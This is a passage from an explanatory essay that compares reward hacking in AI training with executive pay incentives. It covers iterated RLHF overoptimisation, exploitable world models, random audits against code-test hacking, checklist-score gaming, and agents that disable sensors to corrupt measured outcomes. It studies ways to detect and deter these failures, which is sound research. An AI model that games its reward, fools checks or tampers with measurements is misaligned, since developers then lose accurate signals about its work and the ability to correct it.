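Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining helps when the estimator is a reward model. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons between the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model on them, and trained a policy on that reward model for 6,000 steps. As in Gao's experiments, a larger reward model replaced human judges, and its scores were treated as the true quality of an answer.

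In the first round, policies that moved far enough from their starting point ended with negative true scores. By the fourth round, true scores stayed positive at the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the true ones had narrowed. But most methods improved little after the third round, and every method tried still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

Keeping the comparisons from every round gave the best results. This partly reflects having more data, but reward models trained only on the newest comparisons also did better than in the first round, with no more data than before, so fresh data helps in itself. But it did not reliably repair a policy that had already over-optimised. When each round continued from the last round's policy, that policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Restarting from the original policy each time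 was safer, but limited how far the policy could improve.

Even a small step along a critic's gradient can harm a policy. In *Simple Flow Gradient* (2026), moving a pretrained policy's parameters along the gradient by 0.01 per cent of their overall size halved its success rate. Random changes that altered the policy's actions by the same amount did less damage. With a learning rate 150 times smaller than before, the harm was temporary. Success still collapsed for the first 150,000 to 250,000 steps, but it then recovered and reached 85 per cent after a million.

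*FlowDPG* (2026) reports a more useful critic. Over 50 runs of a policy that copied demonstrations, actions in the direction of the critic's gradient, which points towards higher predicted value, tended to bring the robot closer to finishing its task. *FlowDPG* cautions that this result supports the gradient only for the kinds of action that policy already took.

### When people differ in how much they game

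Refitting can also change the slope when agents differ in how much they manipulate the data. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a search engine might want to rank websites by their relevance, $\eta$, but it observes only $x$, which the owners can improve. If the ranking rises by $\beta$ for each unit of $x$, then

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is how good a website's owner is at gaming the ranking and $m$ is how easy $x$ is to manipulate. A steeper rule causes more gaming, and because some owners are better at it than others, $x$ becomes a less reliable guide to relevance.

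In the paper's illustration, a search engine that ignores gaming starts with a slope of 1. It then collects new data, finds that $x$ predicts relevance less well, and lowers the slope. Repeating this leads to a slope of 0.7, where new data no longer change the rule. But the most accurate rule has a slope of about 0.6.

Suppose that relevance has a variance of 1, and that gaming ability is unrelated to relevance and varies enough to produce the stable slope of 0.7. The average squared error is then 0.87 with a slope of 1, 0.30 with a slope of 0.7 and 0.27 with a slope of 0.6. In this example, refitting achieves most of the possible improvement. To get the rest, the search engine has to keep a slope of 0.6 even though the data would then support a slope of about 0.76. If it kept refitting, it would drift back to 0.7.

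If every owner were equally good at gaming, the search engine could subtract the same amount from each website and keep the slope at 1. Likewise, every manager in Stein's model borrows the same amount, so investors lose no information and have no reason to flatten their response. All the harm comes from the borrowing itself. Frankel and Kartik leave out that harm and count only the loss of accuracy. An estimator judged only on accuracy could therefore get a perfect score even while agents waste a great deal trying to influence it.

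### Sharper estimates and larger distortions

Making the estimator more accurate can increase the waste. In the running example, $k$, the variance of permanent changes in earnings divided by that of temporary ones, is 0.5. Suppose better accounting removes most one-off items and raises $k$ to 4. The variance of investors' error about the company's permanent earnings then falls by 79 per cent. Investors also have good reason to respond more strongly to this year's earnings, so $\alpha_0$ rises from 0.5 to 0.83. As a result, the manager borrows 2.55 instead of 1.65, and the annual loss rises from 1.24 to 2.96.

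In *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) find a similar effect when a company chooses how precisely to report its earnings. In their model, the company is equally likely to be strong or weak. Only a strong company can make an intangible investment, such as training its staff. The investment raises the company's long-run value but makes low earnings more likely. A weak company always has low earnings, so investors who see low earnings cannot tell whether the company is weak or is strong and investing.

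Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the opportunity that a strong company takes, and $\sigma$ the chance that its report reveals its earnings. The manager cares $\Omega$ times as much about the share price as about long-run value. If the whole investment is worth $I$ and a strong company's other assets are worth $\Delta$ more than a weak one's, the manager invests until

$$\sigma\,\Omega\,\lambda\,(\Delta + \lambda I) = I\,(1+\lambda^2)$$

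or takes the whole opportunity if disclosure is imprecise enough.

Suppose $I = 10$, $\Delta = 20$ and $\Omega = 1$. If the report reveals earnings no more than two thirds of the time, the manager invests fully. If it always reveals them, the manager takes only half of the opportunity, and a strong company loses 5. Investors are nevertheless better informed. After they see the price, 20 per cent of their initial uncertainty about the company's value remains, down from 50 per cent.

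The problem arises because the company can disclose its earnings but not the value of its investment. If it could disclose its long-run value directly, the manager would invest fully, because the price would reflect the investment's value as soon as the investment was made. Better information about the outcome itself therefore helps, but better information about a signal may do harm if the agent can improve the signal by making the outcome worse.

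Some companies have avoided frequent reporting for this reason. Porsche lost its place in a German share index in 2001 because it refused to publish quarterly results, which it said encouraged short-term thinking. But a promise to disclose less may be hard to keep. A manager who invests and still has high earnings will want to report them, so investors learn to treat silence as bad news. Edmans and colleagues conclude that a legal limit on disclosure could sometimes help companies that want to commit to disclosing less.

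### A fully trained critic with a hidden variable

A critic can also have the wrong slope when nobody is trying to mislead it. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, worked out an example exactly. An agent tries to keep a number $v$ close to zero while a hidden variable keeps pushing it away. The agent's cost is the square of $v$ plus the square of its own push, $u$, and its policy is to push back in proportion to what it observes:

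$$u = -kv$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the response, not the $k$ in Stein's model. With the best value, 1.649, the loss is only 10.4 per cent higher than with the best possible controller. So the agent could do well without observing the hidden variable.

The critic predicts future costs from $v$ alone, using a quadratic curve. The true curve is also quadratic, so the critic can represent it. Training the critic with one-step bootstrapping until it settles makes its predictions right on average, because any remaining average error would keep changing them. But at the best policy, the critic's curve has a curvature of 16.7, while the true curve has a curvature of 1.11.

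When $v$ is far from zero, the hidden variable has often pushed it there and is still pushing. On average, this cancels the agent's efforts to bring $v$ back, so $v$ seems to return to zero very slowly. The critic attributes the lasting costs to $v$ itself, so it greatly overestimates how much the agent would reduce them by moving $v$ closer to zero.

The policy learns to push harder, and even if the critic is fully retrained at every stage, the average update reaches zero only when $k$ is 24.79, about 15 times the best value. The policy's cost is then 35 per cent higher than that of the best policy it could have learned. Retraining doesn't help because the critic already fits its data as well as one-step learning allows.

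Giving the critic access to the hidden variable removes the problem, and the policy settles at the best value. Relying less on bootstrapping also works if $\lambda$ is high enough. At 0.95, which many practitioners consider cautious, the shortfall from the best performance is almost as large as at zero. The shortfall halves by about 0.985 and is 1.5 per cent at 0.99. How high $\lambda$ has to be depends on how long the hidden variable's influence lasts, so a setting that is safe in one environment can fail in another.

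Neural networks trained on the same problem showed a similar pattern. Their median cost was 0.318 with $\lambda$ at 0.9 and 0.234 at 0.99, compared with 0.220 for the best policy of this kind. Giving them the last 32 observations, which contained enough information to estimate the hidden variable, made almost no difference.

The exact results describe the average update, and Gözel does not prove that individual runs reach the predicted end point. Six simulations that started from the best policy all moved away from it, but after 1.2 million steps $k$ had risen only to 4.82. The evidence shows that a fully trained critic can mislead a policy, but it comes from one small control problem, so it does not show how often this happens in larger systems.

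### Why every imperfect estimate has an exploit

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general result. A world model is a learned simulation of an environment, and developers can train a policy inside it instead of in the real one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's true value and $J_2(\pi)$ its value in the simulation. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies that the measures rank in opposite orders:

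$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

The theorem is that such a pair always exists unless one of the measures gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies identically. It holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, so restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies is not enough to rule out an exploit. The theorem also applies when the two measures are a true reward and an imperfect reward model. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

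The proof compares the directions in which the two measures increase fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, some small change to that policy raises one measure and lowers the other, and the policies before and after the change form the pair. If the directions agree throughout an open set, the measures must rank all policies the same way, because their formulas are too regular to agree in one region and disagree elsewhere.

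Refitting an estimator can remove a particular exploit, but the theorem applies again to the new version unless that version ranks every policy correctly. The disagreements may become very small, though, and the paper also proves a limit on their size for rewards between 0 and 1. If the world model's probabilities for what happens next are never wrong by more than one percentage point, and the agent effectively looks no more than 11 steps ahead, then no policy can be better than another by more than 1 in reality and worse by more than 1 in the model. Extending this guarantee to 101 steps requires probabilities that are 100 times as accurate.

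The theorem does not imply that training will find an exploit, or that the policy will end up worse than it began. Suppose the direction that raises the estimate fastest is 60 degrees away from the direction that raises true value fastest. An exploit exists nearby, because some small changes would raise the estimate and lower true value. But a policy that follows the estimate's direction still gains true value, at half the rate of one that follows the true direction. It loses true value only when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. All of Wolf and colleagues' reward models were imperfect, but retraining them still produced better policies.

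## How much reward to hold back until the outcome is known

A designer who cannot make an estimate perfect can still make less of the agent's reward depend on it. With the cost function from the earlier example, Stein's condition for the manager's best choice simplifies to

$$b = 6.6\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{annual loss} = \frac{b^2}{2.2} = 19.8\left(\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)^2$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of shares the manager sells early. At $\pi = 0.2$ the manager borrows 1.65 a year and the company loses 1.24. At $\pi = 0.05$ the marginal cost at which the manager stops is

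$$c'(b) = \frac{1.1}{0.95}\,(1 + 0.05 \times 5) = 1.45$$

so the manager borrows only 0.35. The company gives up 0.44 next year, worth 0.40 today, and loses 0.05.

Cutting early sales by three quarters therefore removes 96 per cent of the loss. The manager borrows much less, and the borrowing that stops is the most wasteful. Banning early sales would save only another 0.05. If each further percentage point of the shares held back cost the company 0.02 a year, the company would do best to let the manager sell about 4.4 per cent early.

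Managers ask for more pay when their shares are held back, because they want money sooner and dislike having their wealth tied up in one company.

### How long managers should wait

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Inderst and Opp weigh these costs against the information gained by waiting. Waiting helps only while later results still reveal something about what the agent did. Edmans and colleagues found that the poor returns lasted two years after buybacks and up to four after acquisitions. A manager whose shares vested after three years could have sold them before the last of those losses. In 2018 Britain's corporate governance code raised the minimum wait from three years to five.

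In *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (2012), Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues work out a contract that removes the incentive to inflate. The company puts the manager's expected future pay into an account, partly in shares and partly in cash, and the manager can withdraw only a portion each year. Withdrawals continue after the manager leaves, for as long as the effects of their last decisions could stay hidden. Otherwise, the manager could sell everything when they left. In the running example, a manager who sold half their shares in the final year would borrow 6.6 and cost the company 19.8.

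The paper gives an example with five years of pay, in which the manager retires after the third year and can hide inflation of the share return for one year. A one-unit rise in the third year's return raises the logarithm of pay by a third in each of the last three years, or 1 in total. If the manager could raise that return by 0.8 by sacrificing 1 unit of the fourth year's return, they would gain 0.8 in total log pay. The contract therefore cuts log pay by 0.4 in each of the last two years for every unit of return lost in the fourth, which cancels the gain.

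An impatient manager needs stronger deterrence because the later loss feels smaller than the earlier gain. If the manager values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, and each year of hiding inflated results reduces the gain from them by 5 per cent, pay has to become about 5.6 per cent more sensitive to returns every year.

Delaying pay also does not ensure that the manager keeps working. Suppose a manager's account holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash. The manager could raise the company's value by 10 per cent by skipping a holiday, which they value at 6 per cent of the account. The work would earn them $600,000, just enough to make up for the lost holiday. If the share price halves, the account falls to $7 million and the holiday is worth $420,000 to them, but the work now earns only $300,000. The company restores the incentive by using $1.2 million of the account's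 cash to buy shares. The manager can't withdraw these shares early, so the purchase does not bring back the incentive to inflate the share price.

### Why inflation rises before a manager leaves

Marinovic and Varas (2019) argue in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* that removing all inflation is usually too expensive. In their model, linking pay to a given year's results encourages work that year. It also discourages inflation in earlier years, because the costs of that inflation would now reduce the manager's pay, but it encourages inflation in the year itself.

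Early in a manager's tenure, the many years of pay still to come can discourage them from inflating results. Near the end, only pay after retirement can do this, and the manager then bears the risk of results they no longer influence. The company has to compensate them for that risk without getting more work in return. The best contract therefore allows some inflation of results, and more of it in the final years, so a rise before a manager leaves does not prove that the board designed the contract badly.

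The two models also differ on when shares should vest. In Marinovic and Varas's contract, shares vest sooner when results are good. Edmans and colleagues warn that this gives the manager a reason to inflate the price and then sell.

*Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) shows that long vesting can even encourage short-termism if the manager might lose the job first. A manager who would forfeit unvested options on dismissal has a strong reason to look successful early. The same could happen in training. Suppose a developer rewards only true outcomes, but stops any project with an estimate below 6 and gives it zero. The agent then gets nothing for project A, which is worth 5 and estimated at 5, but gets 2 for project B, which is worth 2 and estimated at 8. It learns to pick B even though its reward doesn't include any predictions.

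### Taking pay back

Instead of delaying pay, a company can recover it later under a contract term called a clawback. In 2016 the directors of the American bank Wells Fargo took back $69 million from its chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened accounts without customers' consent. By then about 80 per cent of listed American companies had clawbacks, according to *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay, and Accounting Manipulation* (Remesal, 2018).

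In Remesal's model, a company that could always recover the full amount would pay everything early, which suits an impatient manager, and take it back if the results turned out to be false. In practice, recovery is much less certain. The US stock market regulator brought only 14 clawback cases between 2002 and 2012 under the main law then in force, and companies that tried to recover pay on their own sometimes spent more on lawyers than they stood to get back.

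If a company cannot reliably claw back pay, it may need to delay pay as well. Remesal tested this on American companies from 2002 to 2016, using the spread of clawbacks through chains of shared directors to separate their effect from the character of the companies that chose them. Adopting a clawback made unvested pay about 34 per cent more sensitive to performance at companies with few independent directors, where managers can probably resist recovery more easily, but 26 per cent less sensitive at companies with many. Accounting manipulation also became less common, especially at companies with weak oversight.

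Companies usually claw back pay after correcting their accounts or finding misconduct, and the manager in Stein's paper gives the company no reason to do either. Remesal notes that managers may respond to clawbacks by manipulating business decisions instead of the accounts, which is the harm Stein describes.

A developer can take back a reward more easily. If the developer rewards project B with its estimated value of 8 and the outcome later turns out to be 2, they can apply a second update to the stored run with a reward of $-6$. Together, the two updates have about the same effect as one update with a reward of 2, provided the policy has not changed much in between.

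### What waiting buys in training

In generalised advantage estimation, the critic's share of the credit for an action corresponds to $\pi$, and equals $1 - \lambda^{D-1}$ when the outcome is $D$ steps away. Keeping that share to 5 per cent requires a $\lambda$ of 0.9995 over 100 steps and 0.99995 over 1,000. Longer measured returns are also noisier and take longer to collect.

Li and colleagues measured how much computing time some of that waiting takes. When they trained on checked answers, raising the length limit from 4,096 to 5,120 tokens increased average test accuracy by 1.7 points and the computing time for 300 updates from 327 to 388 GPU-hours. The policy rewarded by a frozen critic did at least as well as the one trained on checked answers at the shorter limit, and it needed only 264 GPU-hours, partly because no critic had to be trained.

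With a yes/no reward, like the one that kept Li and colleagues' policies stable, an agent gains nothing by raising an estimate that has already passed the threshold, but it still gains by lifting the estimate for a poor answer just over it. Earnings targets create the same incentive, and in Terry's data research spending grew more slowly at companies that only just met theirs. A threshold is therefore safest when few cases lie close to it.

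Developers can also phase out the predicted reward, as Zhao and colleagues did in film editing. The policy then gets frequent guidance while it is too unskilled to earn much reward from outcomes, and has less incentive to optimise for the judge's scores later. This only works if outcomes start arriving before the phase-out begins.

### Checking a random fraction

Suppose a developer rewards the estimate but checks the true outcome of a random fraction $q$ of projects, and the agent cannot tell which. For a checked project, the outcome replaces the estimate, and the agent pays a penalty $F$ if the estimate was too high. Project A earns 5 either way. Project B earns on average

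$$8(1-q) + q(2-F) = 8 - q(6+F)$$

so B stops paying when $q$ is above $3/(6+F)$.

| Projects checked | Penalty above which A beats B |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 |
| **25%** | 6 |
| **10%** | 24 |
| **5%** | 54 |
| **1%** | 294 |

When outcomes depend on luck, a penalty large enough to stop the inflation can make the agent too cautious. Suppose A returns 10 or nothing with equal chances. Its estimate of 5 is correct on average, but A incurs the penalty in half of its checks. At a 10 per cent checking rate, the penalty has to exceed 48 to make A better than B, and A then earns less than 2.6 on average. An agent offered a safe project worth 3 would choose it over A, even though A is worth 5 on average.

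The developer can avoid this by correcting in both directions. For each checked project, the difference (outcome minus estimate) is divided by $q$ and added to the estimate to give the agent's reward. At a 10 per cent checking rate, B earns 8 when unchecked and $8 - 60 = -52$ when checked, which averages 2. A's good and bad luck cancel, so it averages 5. Every project earns its true value on average at any checking rate, but the rewards are very noisy, with a standard deviation of 18 for B.

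That noise lowers accuracy in practice. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with a check that they could fool and a limited number of more reliable checks. In a programming version of Countdown, two unbiased corrections of this kind suppressed hacking, but accuracy on new problems ended 6 to 12 points below that of the paper's own scheme. Using the reliable check on every answer gave accuracy within about two points of that scheme, which used only 28 per cent as many reliable checks. The two corrections lost accuracy because of their randomness and because of which answers they checked.

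The more successful scheme first checks problems on which few of the model's attempts pass the quick test. Training compares several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. If seven pass, each of them has an advantage of 0.38. Catching a hack therefore matters more when it is the only success, because its advantage is seven times that of a hack that is one of seven successes.

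Correcting a model by penalising the hacks that checks uncover can also make correct answers less likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that this can happen when correct answers and hacks depend on the same parameters of the network. If the correction is too weak, ordinary training reinforces hacks faster than the correction suppresses them, and they keep becoming more common. The paper proposes adjusting the direction of the correction to avoid harming correct answers.

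### Measuring the gap

Checked outcomes also show whether inflation is happening. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap for a policy $\pi$ as

$$g(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

where $\hat J$ is its average estimated value and $J$ its average true value, on the same scale. Subtracting the gap of the starting policy, $g(\pi_0)$, separates errors that were there from the beginning from those that training added. That difference is the inflation caused by training. The paper recommends reporting both averages as well, because the gap can widen while true value is still rising.

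*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked both in a model trained to give medical answers that score well on a checklist. On a separate set of medical questions, the checklist score and a more trustworthy score both rose at first. The trustworthy score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the checklist score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. The training reward averaged 98 per cent over the last 200 steps, so a developer who watched only that would have had no reason to stop training.

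The developer has to measure the gap on the policy's current behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that judge robots' behaviour, explains that a scorer's error rate on held-out examples applies to later behaviour only if that behaviour comes from the same pool. Selecting behaviour for its high scores changes the pool, as happened with Bakshi and Bose's drawer scorer.

Testing whether the estimator still ranks current behaviour correctly is not enough either. In one of Li and colleagues' failing runs, the critic's chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random incorrect one fell by only about one percentage point per 100 steps. When outcomes are clear, a few hundred checked answers are enough to measure the gap between the average reward and the average true result. If the reward and the true result disagree on 7 per cent of answers, checking 500 gives the gap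 a standard error of about 1.2 points, small enough to detect a gap of 5 points.

When outcomes take years, the developer can measure the gap only for policies that training has long since replaced. As a substitute, *No Free Checker* suggests reporting how often a panel of judges not used in training rejects behaviour that the training judge approved. This misses any mistake that the panel shares with the training judge.

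### When the outcome is the greater danger

All these remedies assume that the measured outcome is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues object that giving it more weight also gives the agent more reason to corrupt it. Suppose the agent can choose A, B or a third project, C, in which it disables a sensor. The developer gives the measured outcome a weight of $w$ and the judge's estimate a weight of $1 - w$.

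| | Estimate | Measured outcome | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, honest work** | 5 | 5 | 5 | $5$ |
| **B, overrated work** | 8 | 2 | 2 | $8 - 6w$ |
| **C, disabled sensor** | 0 | 8 | 2 | $8w$ |

B beats A when $w$ is below 50 per cent, and C beats A when $w$ is above 62.5 per cent. The agent chooses A, the honest work, only between those weights. If the judge gives C its correct value of 2 instead of 0, C earns $2 + 6w$ and beats A once $w$ passes 50 per cent, so no weight makes the agent choose A.

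Inflated estimates are the main danger when the judge relies on what the agent shows it and the agent cannot alter the record of what happened, as with the shopping assistant. If the agent can tamper with the measurement and has many steps to do it, the main danger is corrupted outcomes. Waiting longer gives the agent more steps, as in Farquhar and colleagues' box-pushing world.

Deferred pay has a milder version of this problem. A manager whose shares vest in five years is paid according to the share price at that time, which is another estimate that they can inflate.

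Random checks can protect against both dangers if the inspector looks at how the agent got its result as well as the recorded number. An inspector who finds the disabled sensor can value C at 2. If the developer rewards uninspected projects on the measured outcome, C earns $8 - q(6+F)$, as B did, and the same penalties deter it. But if inspectors miss half of the disabled sensors, the developer has to inspect twice as many projects to get the same protection.
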